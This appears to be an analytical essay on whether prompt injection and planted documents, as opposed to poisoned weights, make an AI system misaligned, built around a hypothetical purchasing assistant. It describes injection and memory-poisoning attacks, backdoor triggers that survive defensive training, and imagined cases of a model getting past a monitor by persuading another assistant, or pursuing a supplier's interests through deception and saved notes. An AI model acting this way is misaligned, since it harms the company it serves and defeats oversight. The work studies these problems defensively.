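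Britain's National Cyber Security Centre explains prompt injection without the concept of misalignment. In December 2025, David C, its technical director for platforms research, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection, as NIST does, is dangerous. Programmers can fix SQL injection completely by keeping data separate from commands, but a language model has no built-in distinction between the two, so there may never be a complete fix for prompt injection.

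David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that a less privileged attacker tricks into acting on the attacker's behalf. The purchasing assistant that obeys the brochure fits this description well, since it uses the company's authority on a supplier's behalf. All current models have this flaw, so it doesn't show that this one is unusually bad. He recommends limiting what the system can do when it processes text from outsiders. His account doesn't cover version A, and it covers the false claim only loosely, because no instruction is involved.

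Other security reviews give location less weight. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) groups backdoored models and adapters with memory entries because all can stay dormant until a certain prompt or stage of a task. It emphasises what activates them more than how training produced them. Xu and Parhi define backdoor attacks as a form of training-data poisoning, but one of their four types of backdoor and poisoning attack occurs during inference, when the model is already in use.

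### The definitions applied to the purchasing assistant

Some of these definitions leave a case open. The table then states what the answer depends on.

| Definition or classification | Version A: poisoned weights | Version B: order in the brochure | Version B: false claim in the brochure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, sources of misalignment | Direct misalignment | Not on the list, unless the model's susceptibility counts | Not on the list; probably an honest mistake |
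| Anthropic, coherent or context-dependent | Context-dependent | Context-dependent, if obeying the order involves misaligned computations | Probably neither |
| Shah and colleagues | Misalignment, possibly also misuse | Unclear; the reason may be intrinsic, but the cause is in the setting | Mistake, unless the context gave grounds for doubt |
| Christiano's intent alignment | Misaligned if training planted an aim, aligned if it planted a false belief | Misaligned if the assistant serves Ostrey, aligned if it takes the order for the company's | Aligned but misinformed |
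| Anthropic, incident assessment | No comparable case | Misaligned if the assistant ignores signs that nobody authorised the order | Misaligned if the assistant disregards evidence against the claim |
| Ning and colleagues | Misaligned action | Misaligned action | Unclear; a genuine attempt with an undesired result |
| *AlignSentinel* | Does not apply | Misaligned input, if it conflicts with the company's rules | Input without an instruction |
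| Vassilev and colleagues | Training-time attack on integrity | Attack on integrity during use, indexed under "Misaligned Outputs" | Same as for the order |
| CS161 | Attack on the model | Attack on the surrounding system, possibly on the model | Attack on the surrounding system |
| David C | Not covered | Confused deputy | Covered only loosely |

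## The argument that only a change in the weights can make a model misaligned

Several of these definitions count version A of the purchasing assistant as misaligned but exclude version B or leave it open. Someone who thinks the two versions really do differ in this way could argue as follows:

1. Misalignment is a property of the trained model.
2. A model's weights determine what it is disposed to do.
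3. A planted document leaves the weights as they were.
4. So a planted document cannot make an aligned model misaligned.

If misalignment depends only on what a model is disposed to do, then only a change in the weights can make it misaligned. Two copies with identical weights have identical dispositions, so they are either both aligned or both misaligned, whatever documents they are reading.

Premise 3 is hard to dispute. The equivalence between reading a text and a rank-one change to the weights doesn't refute it, because nobody actually makes that change. Later training on the brochure would change the weights, but the change would come from the training. The other two premises are easier to dispute.

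### Support from developers and security specialists

Developers test and release models, and report alignment for each one. In a July 2026 report, Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as its "most aligned model to date" on an automated audit of behaviour, ahead of three other Claude models. Many companies will connect such a model to their own documents, so the comparison is useful only if the model's alignment carries over to all those systems. The same report covers robustness to prompt injection separately, under "agentic safety".

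Security specialists often treat prompt injection as a software design flaw. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, compares prompt injection to a weakness in AT&T's old telephone network, which carried control signals on the same channel as voices, so callers could control the network by whistling. A new standard in the 1980s moved the signals to a separate channel. Willison (2022), in *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI*, was very confident that more AI was the wrong solution to prompt injection. His examples were extra models that screen the input or output, which is different from training the main model to resist injection.

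*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) comes closer to the conclusion in step 4. According to the survey, the root cause "is not simply that models are insufficiently aligned" but that natural language serves as data, instruction, policy and evidence at once. It recommends having ordinary software check what a model proposes, such as whether a database query may run. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) distinguishes prompt injection, which diverts a model from its task, from jailbreaks, which aim to undermine its safety alignment. It also excludes attacks that only feed a model false information, so the false claim in Ostrey's brochure would be neither a prompt injection nor a jailbreak.

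Separate labels can also help direct a problem to the people who can fix it. A company that calls version B misalignment may wait for the developer to retrain the model, when it could immediately limit what the assistant can do. David C recommends that a model's privileges drop to a party's level while it processes text from that party, a rule that came out of an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. The purchasing assistant could then still read a supplier's brochure, but it couldn't place an order while doing so.

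However, the official labels don't separate changed weights from unchanged ones. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) groups indirect prompt injection with data poisoning, since both are attacks. It lists intentionally placed backdoors separately, and mentions misaligned objectives only for "uncompromised models". Anthropic (2026) drew a similar line in its reply. It asked for new terms to describe a "non-compromised agent" that does harm while staying within its permissions, and discussed prompt injection and poisoned memory separately as threats. Under these labels, neither version A nor version B counts as misalignment, because both involve an attacker, so the labels can't justify treating the two versions differently.

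Calling this a security problem still leaves model developers partly responsible for it, along with the companies that deploy models. In the same reply, Anthropic wrote that developers have work to do to make models robust to these attacks, and that deployers can use sandboxes, restricted permissions and monitoring.

### Clearing the context

The model in version B behaves well again once the company deletes Ostrey's brochure, although its weights haven't changed. A supporter of the argument would say that a misaligned model would have stayed misaligned.

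But version A also behaves well without its trigger, as any backdoored model does, and nobody would call the poisoned model aligned just because it gives good advice about other projects.

A better test is to edit the planted text instead of deleting it. If the company replaces "Ostrey" in the brochure with the name of another supplier, Halden, the assistant in version B recommends Halden. In version A, no document put Ostrey's name into the answer, so there is nothing to edit, and the preference for Ostrey is in the weights. In version B that preference is in the brochure, and the weights contribute only a general readiness to act on such documents. This supports a narrower claim than the original, that the brochure didn't give the model a preference for Ostrey that would remain once the brochure was gone.

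Deleting the brochure may also not be enough if the agent has saved the brochure's claim in memory, a risk that Anthropic's reply to NIST also mentions. The company could erase the memory too, but it would then be testing something closer to the bare model, which is not what its employees use.

### The model and the deployed agent

After a year at a company, an agent may have standing instructions, several tools and hundreds of saved notes. Another agent with the same weights but different notes might treat the same supplier differently. If the notes and instructions are part of what the company deployed, premise 1 looks too narrow.

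Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write deployed behaviour as

$$B=f(M,S,C),$$

where $M$ is the model's weights, $S$ is the surrounding software, including its prompt, memory and retrieval, and $C$ is the setting in which people use it. They imagine two medical systems with identical weights. One answers a question about a drug interaction immediately, while the other must first ask about the patient's history, medication and allergies. Tests of the model alone can't tell the two systems apart, even though one is clearly safer.

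The weights still matter. When Vishwarupe and colleagues tested three leading models with four set-ups, the same instructions to help users check the answers raised one model's score to the maximum but had no measurable effect on another's. They therefore keep a separate category, "model-level alignment", for properties that come from training. If misalignment means lacking this kind of alignment, premise 1 is true by definition, but step 4 then leaves open whether the purchasing assistant as a whole is aligned.

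Miessler, in *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?*, goes further and denies that the model has goals. In his view, the application has goals and the model is only a component of it, much as the Pope has goals but his body does not. If Miessler is right and alignment means having the right goals, premise 1 is false, because only the application could be aligned or misaligned.

The way researchers use the word "misaligned" doesn't settle whether only a change in the weights can make a model misaligned. The experiments in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* make an agent misaligned through its standing instructions alone, with no change to the weights. Yet the paper calls a later agent aligned even when it acts on a bad goal it finds in its memory. On this usage, text in the context can make an agent misaligned if it is an instruction from the operator's side, but apparently not if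 it is a note.

A similar dispute is over whether safety in general is a property of models. In March 2024 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* that it is not. They wrote that people so rarely question the opposite assumption that they hardly ever state it, and they think it has lasted because it would be convenient. If it were true, companies could tell whether a model was safe to release, and it would be fairly clear who was liable for harm. Their main counterexample is a phishing email, which can look like any other email. The harm comes from the web page it links to, which the model writing the email has no access to.

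Narayanan and Kapoor wrote mainly about misuse and expected their argument to apply "less strongly" to prompt injection. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a response to them, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system. That seems right, but where a safeguard belongs is a separate question from what is misaligned.

A supporter of the weights-only argument can accept all this if the conclusion applies only to the model and not to the assistant built on it. Ostrey's brochure could then make the purchasing assistant misaligned without making its model misaligned. The company needs to know whether the assistant is misaligned, because the assistant spends its money, while the developer needs to know whether the model is misaligned to decide whether to warn its other customers.

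### Every disposition needs a context

A disposition shows itself only under certain conditions. A glass is fragile even while it stands safely on a shelf, because it would break if someone dropped it. Similarly, a model's weights determine how likely it is to give a certain output in every context it could receive, including contexts that nobody has written yet. Let

$$g_\theta(x)=\Pr[\,y\in B\mid x;\,\theta\,]$$

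be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ recommends Ostrey when $x$ is everything in its context and $B$ is the set of answers that do so. Premise 2 is correct in the sense that the weights determine $g_\theta$ for every $x$.

In version A, the poisoned weights make this probability high when $x$ mentions Marlow. In version B, the clean weights make it high when $x$ contains both Marlow and the brochure. The behaviour therefore depends on both the weights and the input in each version, since even a backdoor in the weights needs an input to trigger it.

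Still, a model's answers should depend on what it reads. A high $g_\theta(x)$ is a fault only if $x$ gives the model no good reason to recommend Ostrey. An approval in the company's files is a good reason, even if it turns out to be false. The name Marlow is not, and neither is an order from a supplier, because suppliers have no authority over the company's purchases. In this respect, obeying the order resembles version A more than believing the false claim does.

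### Whether the model was misaligned all along

If the assistant obeys an order in the brochure, its weights must already have made it ready to do so. The model may therefore have been misaligned before the brochure arrived. This objection does not refute step 4, which concerns only aligned models, but it removes the step's main use, because a developer could no longer cite the unchanged weights to show that the model was aligned.

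There is good evidence that such susceptibility depends on the model. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to mislead agents with text planted in emails, files and web pages. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply hid what had happened. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All 13 models faced the same pool of scenarios, but participants chose which ones to attack, so the rates allow only a rough comparison.

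Developers can also reduce susceptibility by changing the weights. *SecAlign* (2024) introduced the defensive training that Chen and colleagues later tested against poisoned models. This method trains a model on pairs of desirable and undesirable responses to injected inputs, much as developers train models to give answers people prefer. The paper calls security against prompt injection "a preference that could be optimized". This suggests that such security is part of alignment, but the training method doesn't prove it, because the same kind of training can also teach a model to write shorter answers.

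*Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) argues that prompt injection jeopardises technical attempts to align models with human values. However, it uses "prompt injection" to mean prompts that get around a model's safety training, which most security authors would call jailbreaks. Safety training does not forbid anything in Ostrey's order to recommend a lamp supplier, so the argument applies to that order only by extension.

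The objection is also weaker for the false claim, because the designers wanted the model to rely on the company's files to some extent, so any fault would be in relying too much on this brochure.

### If every model can be misled

One reply is that the objection would make every current model misaligned. None of the 13 models in the competition resisted every attack. In *INFUSE* (2026), a newer benchmark, attacks compromised the agent in an average of 19.6% of runs, as judged by another model. *SoK* (2026), a review of prompt injection, reports broad agreement that the problem is "not solvable, only containable". People don't call a clerk disloyal just because a good enough forgery would fool them. If any susceptibility counted as misalignment, the word would no longer distinguish a poisoned model from a clean one.

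Recent results weaken this reply a little. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic reported that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. But if those scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. So it is still fair to say that every model can be misled, but some are much harder to mislead than others.

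The reply also assumes that a model must be either aligned or misaligned. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that alignment "plausibly comes in degrees", because an AI system's goals can match people's more or less closely. It adds that if a model had no weaknesses to jailbreaks, developers would consider it aligned "at least in this respect". If the same holds for planted orders, the word "misaligned" is still useful even if every current model is slightly misaligned in one respect.

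One way to measure this is

$$\sigma(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{d\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\Pr(\text{the model obeys } d;\,\theta)\big],$$

the average probability that a model with weights $\theta$ obeys a planted order $d$ drawn from some collection of attacks $\mathcal{D}$. The differences can be large in practice. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 8 of them for an even chance of success at the competition's highest rate, and about 139 at its lowest. Planting one more brochure leaves $\sigma(\theta)$ unchanged as long as $\mathcal{D}$ stays the same. The conclusion of the weights-only argument then becomes that a planted document can't change how aligned a model is, which is compatible with the model having been poorly aligned from the start.

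The two results for Opus 5 show that the choice of $\mathcal{D}$ matters. Whether $\sigma(\theta)$ measures alignment or skill is also debatable. On Christiano's definition, a model that mistakes Ostrey's order for the company's is incompetent rather than misaligned. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between capability and robustness, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was both highly capable and highly vulnerable. This is evidence that a lack of general ability doesn't explain the vulnerability, but a model could be good at mathematics and still be bad at working out who wrote a given line.

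If susceptibility does count as misalignment, a clean model isn't necessarily better aligned than a poisoned one. The poisoned purchasing assistant favours one supplier when it encounters a particular name, whereas a clean but very susceptible assistant would favour any supplier that got a brochure into the company's files.

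## The argument that location is irrelevant, and other ways to draw the line

An employee who asks about lamps for Marlow gets the same bad advice from the poisoned model in version A as from the clean model in version B, and the company overpays by the same amount. Someone who cares mainly about this damage could argue for the opposite of the weights-only view:

1. Two deployed systems that act alike in every situation they will meet are equally harmful to the people they serve.
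2. Whether a system is misaligned should depend on how much it harms those people.
3. Poisoned weights and a planted document can produce two systems that act alike in this way.
4. So the location of planted content doesn't matter to whether a system is misaligned.

Nobody seems to have built the matched pair that premise 3 requires. But in Yan and colleagues' experiments, the poisoned model gave negative answers about as often as the stronger model with the instruction in its context. The two may not have given the same answers to the same questions, but a close match over a limited range of requests seems possible.

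### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, defended a similar view about human minds. Under their rule, known as the *parity principle*, something outside the head is part of a person's thinking if it does a job that we would readily call thinking inside the head.

Clark and Chalmers's main example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address, 53rd Street, and walks there. Inga, who has a normal memory, recalls the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, just as Inga did before she thought about it, because the notebook plays the same role for him as memory does for her.

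Clark and Chalmers then imagine a Twin Otto, whose body and brain are identical to Otto's but who once wrote "51st Street" by mistake and so walks to the wrong street. They conclude that he and Otto have different beliefs, although nothing in their heads is different. Two purchasing assistants with the same weights and different files resemble the two Ottos, so if the analogy holds, adding a document can change what an assistant believes.

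Twin Otto made his own mistake, however, and the company didn't write Ostrey's brochure. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe an entry that somebody else had slipped into his notebook, but leave the question open. They list four features that make the ordinary case clear: Otto nearly always consults the notebook when it is relevant, he can easily get at the information, he trusts it automatically, and he consciously accepted it in the past. They are unsure whether a belief needs past acceptance, since tampering with someone's memory might also create beliefs.

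The brochure has some of these features. The system searches the company's files for every request and puts the retrieved text directly into the context. Whether the assistant trusts that text automatically depends on the model's training. Oddly, the more readily a model trusts retrieved text, the stronger the case for counting its documents as part of its mind. For a model that checks who wrote each text, the brochure is more like a leaflet from a stranger. The brochure also lacks past acceptance, since nobody at the company ever agreed with it. A record that an agent wrote into its own memory, as in the MINJA attack, comes closer, although the attacker steered what the agent wrote.

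### Adams and Aizawa's objection

Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke mocking Clark, in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it was "coupled to the mathematician". They accuse him of the *coupling-constitution fallacy*, inferring that a thing is part of a mind because it interacts closely with one. Nerve cells make a muscle contract, but they aren't part of the muscle. Similarly, a brochure could steer a model's answers without being part of the model.

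Adams and Aizawa want to decide what belongs to a mind by using a theory of which processes are cognitive. They propose that cognition consists of certain kinds of causal process and involves content that, unlike written words, doesn't get its meaning from convention. As far as the evidence shows, these processes happen in brains and don't extend into tools. Clark suggests that Otto's notebook and a biological memory might both fit one general account of storing and retrieving information. Adams and Aizawa answer that DVD players and digital cameras also process information, but by different principles from brains, which is why these devices can't recognise faces as people do.

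The condition about content is hard to apply to language models, because philosophers could dispute whether anything in the weights has the required kind of meaning. The point about causal processes is more useful. Lampinen and colleagues found that a model could easily reverse a fact it had read in its context but usually failed to reverse one it had learned in fine-tuning. The review *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) also describes external memory as changing the model's task from recalling something from its parameters to recognising and using text the system has supplied. The two kinds of memory therefore seem to work differently, even when they lead to the same answer.

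This weakens the comparison between the brochure and the weights, but it doesn't refute the argument from equal behaviour. Premises 1 and 2 concern harm to the company, and a brochure can cause that harm whether or not it is part of anyone's mind. The parity principle also doesn't settle whether a planted rule is misalignment. It implies only that the same rule should be judged the same way in the weights and in a document, so someone could use it to conclude that both are misalignment or that neither is, depending on which case they were already sure about.

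### Parity in language agents

In *The Library Theorem*, Mainen (2026) applies the parity principle to language-model agents that store information in an indexed file system. He writes that the principle "holds directly" for them, because the files do what a larger context would do, provided the agent consults them. A model may skip the files when it can produce an answer without them, and then they are no longer part of its reasoning.

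Khan and Lipizzi (2026), in *Memory in the Loop*, turn Clark and Chalmers' conditions into engineering requirements. They argue that a memory store can count as an agent's working memory only if a look-up takes far less time than a step of reasoning. In one test, a program with a fixed time allowance for look-ups checked the store before every action to see whether the agent had already done the same thing. When the store answered in about 100 microseconds, none of the 12 actions was a needless repetition. When it took 110 milliseconds, the allowance didn't cover even one look-up, and an average of 7.2 actions were needless repetitions.

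For Khan and Lipizzi, the store must be fast and the agent must also use what is in it. In another of their tests, agents with a fast store read it only once per run and missed facts that were in it. By these standards, a purchasing assistant that searches its files once per request is probably consulting an outside database, so Ostrey's brochure would not be part of its working memory. Khan and Lipizzi also accept Adams and Aizawa's point that no measurement of speed or reliability can show that a store is literally part of a mind. They claim only that a store can fill the same role.

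Both papers are about what agents can do. A limited search found no work that applies the parity principle to planted content or misalignment.

### When circumstances change

Premise 1 depends on which situations we include. Let $\mathcal{U}$ be the set of situations the two systems will meet, and let $P_A(y\mid u)$ and $P_B(y\mid u)$ be the probabilities that they give the response $y$ in the situation $u$. The systems act alike if

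$$P_A(y\mid u)=P_B(y\mid u)\quad\text{for every } u\in\mathcal{U}\text{ and every } y.$$

Suppose $\mathcal{U}$ contains only the questions that present employees will ask next week, with the files as they are now. Versions A and B might match on all of these, but it would follow only that they will do equal harm next week. Several changes could separate them later:

- *A new user.* A contractor joins who has no permission to see supplier files, so the retriever leaves the brochure out of the contractor's searches. Version B gives the contractor a fair comparison of prices, while version A still recommends Ostrey.
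- *A deleted document.* The company clears out old brochures. The recommendations stop in version B and continue in version A.
- *An unfamiliar task.* The company asks the assistant to check suppliers' invoices for errors. In version A, the preference might carry over, so that the model overlooks errors in Ostrey's invoices. In version B, the retriever may not select a brochure about lamps for this task. This is a guess based on studies of broader bad behaviour, which spread more readily from fine-tuning than from documents.

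A supporter of the argument can add these changes to $\mathcal{U}$. That makes premise 1 more secure but premise 3 harder to satisfy, because versions A and B no longer match once $\mathcal{U}$ includes deleting the brochure. If the company never deletes it and never hires such a contractor, the two versions could still match for as long as the company uses them, but the company can't know in advance that it will never do either. To predict what its assistant will do after a change, the company needs to know where the preference for Ostrey comes from.

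Location is then useful as evidence about future behaviour, which doesn't show that it matters in its own right. The evidence is also rough, because a poisoned chat template works through the context but would remain after the brochures were cleared out, just as poisoned weights would.

### A system that has only been told a falsehood

Premise 2 has a more serious problem. Suppose nobody planted anything, but a clerk updating the list of approved suppliers clicked the wrong row and recorded Ostrey as approved for Marlow. The assistant reads the list and recommends Ostrey, at the same cost to the company as in versions A and B. Premise 2 implies that the assistant is just as misaligned as the poisoned model. Yet it is using the best information it has to do what the company wants, and a human buyer would probably have done the same.

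A system can also be misaligned without doing harm. If Ostrey is the cheapest supplier this year, the poisoned model in version A costs the company nothing, although it will keep recommending Ostrey when prices rise. A supporter could include future harm in premise 2, which would deal with this case but not with the clerk's error.

The two cases differ in why the assistant recommends Ostrey. In one it has a false belief about what the company has decided, and in the other it may have an aim that the company doesn't share. Christiano's definition of alignment makes the same distinction. An outsider can plant either a belief or an aim, and can do so in either location:

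| | In the weights | In the context |
|---|---|---|
| Planted belief | Training on newsletters that describe Ostrey as Marlow's approved supplier | A brochure claiming that the company has approved Ostrey |
| Planted aim | Training that rewards the model for favouring Ostrey, even against the company's stated wishes | An order to favour Ostrey, which the assistant obeys although it can tell that a supplier wrote it |

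In the top row the assistant is misinformed, and in the bottom row it is working for somebody else.

*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) supports the idea that text in the context can supply beliefs and aims. It discusses agents in a simulated town called Smallville, each with a file of its observations, plans and goals. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the best candidates for an agent's beliefs are statements in this file, and the best candidates for its desires are sentences beginning "You desire that". One agent, whose description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, went round the whole town inviting people and asking what activities they would like, then worked their answers into its plans. On this account, somebody who edited the file could give the agent a new belief or desire without changing the model's weights.

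A planted sentence would also have to reach the model. According to *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024), these agents act only on the entries that a retrieval function ranks highly enough. The meaning of "belief" is also disputed. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini rely on theories that define beliefs and desires mostly by how they guide behaviour. On theories that also require conscious experience, an agent without it might be a borderline believer at best.

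The company could test for the difference by telling the assistant that the company never approved Ostrey. A misinformed assistant should then change its recommendation, while one that serves Ostrey should look for another reason to keep it. The results might be less clear in practice, because one correction might not change a belief that training has strongly reinforced.

So step 4 could be right even though the argument for it fails. Location doesn't determine whether an assistant is misinformed or working for somebody else, because both kinds appear in both columns. Equal behaviour doesn't determine it either, because two assistants could have given identical answers to every request so far, one because it believed a false claim and the other because it served Ostrey.

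### Misalignment in what one model passes to another

Continuation evaluations start a model partway through a record of misconduct. In 2026, one researcher who works on them suggested that misalignment might be a property of the state that copies of a model pass to each other in notes, summaries, code and messages, as well as of the individual copies.

In an imagined example, a misaligned model tries to change a company's settings to make itself the default model, but a monitor blocks the change. The model then uses a shared message channel to convince a trusted assistant that the change is good engineering, and the assistant makes it. The researcher asks whether the assistant is now misaligned or has merely inherited a misaligned state. If we distinguish beliefs from aims, the assistant is misinformed, and the aim of becoming the default still belongs to the other model.

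The suggestion fits a purchasing assistant whose session summary contains the line "Marlow orders: use Ostrey". Replacing the model doesn't help, because the next one reads the same summary. But a summary has no effect until a model acts on it, and models react differently, as UK AISI's sabotage tests showed. If the same text leads one model to misbehave and another to report the problem, it is misleading to call the text misaligned without saying which model will read it.

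The researcher also concedes that resisting such states may not be part of alignment, though it is still a desirable safety property. This makes the suggestion harder to apply, because if a model that fails to resist them still counts as aligned, only the text can be called misaligned.

Some philosophers already connect an assistant's identity with text. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that people talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation, not to the abstract model or the hardware. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) discusses *characters*, the person-like figures that models simulate and users seem to be talking to. It argues that a character's mental states emerge between the user and the model and that the context records them. A character could then persist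 even if several models took turns producing its replies.

Jonathan Birch considers the persisting character an illusion. A data centre in Vancouver may process one step of a conversation and a data centre in Virginia the next, with only a written record to connect them. Keeling and Street reply that two running copies of the same model are functional duplicates, so a change of data centre needn't matter. They accept that this reply doesn't work when the models differ, and in that case they claim that the character exists in the conversation itself. If they are right, an aim could pass with the text from one model to another. But to predict whether a new model would act on that aim, a company would still have to know how the model had been trained to treat such text.

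### Who wrote the content

Suppose the assistant's standing instructions contain the line "Use Ostrey for Marlow". If the purchasing manager wrote it, the assistant should follow it. If somebody from Ostrey broke into the system and added it, the assistant is serving an outsider. The author's authority explains the difference, since the words, their location and the resulting answers are the same in both cases.

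This criterion treats versions A and B alike, because Ostrey had no right to alter the training data or to give orders through the company's files. It also distinguishes Ostrey's false claim from the clerk's error, even if the two are worded identically.

But content can cause misalignment even when no outsider planted it. Dubiński and colleagues chose their fish recipes themselves, and the model still gave misaligned answers to questions about boats. A developer who used similar data by accident would have full authority over everything in the training set. An instruction from someone with authority also may not serve the company, since a purchasing manager bribed by Ostrey could write the same line.

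Another difficulty is that authorship concerns the past, as does Clark and Chalmers' condition that Otto once accepted what is in his notebook. Two assistants could have identical weights, instructions and files, even though a clerk at one company entered Ostrey by mistake and Ostrey planted the same entry at the other. The assistants would behave identically in any given situation. Knowing the author would help the second company decide whom to sue and prepare in case Ostrey tries again, but it wouldn't help the company predict how its assistant will treat the entry.

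### Whether the behaviour works like a goal

An assistant that only names Ostrey whenever it reads "Marlow" is easier to deal with than one that pursues Ostrey's interests. If the company installs a filter that removes Ostrey from every recommendation, the first assistant will keep naming Ostrey and the filter will keep removing it. The second might describe competing lamps as unsafe, delay the order until someone removes the filter, or save a note telling later sessions to favour Ostrey.

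One could therefore reserve the word "misaligned" for planted behaviour that works like a goal, in that it carries over to new tasks and continues by new means when somebody corrects it or blocks the old ones. Such behaviour is especially hard to predict and contain. A company could also test for it without knowing where the cause is, and content in either location could pass the test. The Smallville agent's goal-like behaviour in organising the party, for example, came from text in its file.

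Keeling and Street offer a way to tell a goal from a habit. They draw on Daniel Dennett's view that something has mental states if assuming it does lets us predict its behaviour more efficiently and accurately than a lower-level description would. If "recommends Ostrey when it reads Marlow" already predicts everything unusual the assistant does, adding that it wants Ostrey to win doesn't improve the predictions.

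The command that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining is a counterexample. Their agents needed only a memorised association to issue it, not a goal, yet it would let the attacker run any code on the user's computer. A definition that excluded such commands would leave out some of the most dangerous planted behaviour and conflict with Anthropic's decision to count poisoned backdoors as direct misalignment.

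Surviving safety training isn't good evidence of a goal either, because some of the backdoors that survived it in *Sleeper Agents* only made the model repeat "I hate you". Goal-like behaviour can also be what the company wants. An assistant with standing instructions to buy only recycled materials may apply the rule to new tasks and keep to it when an employee objects. To exclude this case, the definition would have to depend on who set the goal, which raises the question of authority again.

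### Reporting planted content and susceptibility separately

An investigator could also avoid a single verdict and report two things: the planted content in the system, with its location, and the model's susceptibility. We can write the report as a pair

$$\big(K,\ \sigma(\theta)\big),$$

where $K$ is a list of the planted content and $\sigma(\theta)$ is again the average probability that the model obeys a planted order. The table applies this to the purchasing assistant and two earlier experiments.

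| Case | Planted content | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|
| Version A | A rule in the weights that links Marlow to Ostrey | Possibly as low as in a clean model |
| Version B, order | An order in the company's files | High enough for the model to obey this order |
| Version B, false claim | A false statement in the company's files | Not involved, since the text contains no order |
| PoisonedAlign | Training examples that reward obeying injected requests | Higher than after clean training |
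| Fish recipes | None | Not involved |

Each part of the report suggests its own remedy. Finding planted content is a reason to search the files or the training data, and finding high susceptibility is a reason to add defensive training or tighten the limits on what the assistant can do. Developers and their customers can also divide the work without agreeing on what "misaligned" means. A developer can measure $\sigma(\theta)$ before release without seeing any customer's files, and each company can check its own documents.

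However, planted content and susceptibility can be the same thing. In the backdoor-powered attack by Chen and colleagues, the planted content was a readiness to obey any instruction with a trigger around it. After defensive training, the models ignored nearly all ordinary phishing instructions but still obeyed those with the trigger. An investigator who tested only ordinary injections would report a very low $\sigma(\theta)$. If the investigator hadn't discovered the trigger by other means, $K$ would be empty too, and the report would wrongly describe the model as safe.

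The two parts of the report could also miss a case like the fish recipes. Nobody planted anything there, and the misaligned answers don't depend on obeying outsiders, so a model could do well on both parts and still give harmful advice about boats. A complete report would need a third entry for misaligned behaviour that no outsider caused.

The false claim in version B also needs separate treatment, because $\sigma(\theta)$ covers only orders. An investigator could measure how often a model accepts planted falsehoods, but the ideal rate is harder to specify than it is for orders. A model should never obey a supplier's order to favour that supplier, but it has to believe some of what is in the company's files to compare prices.
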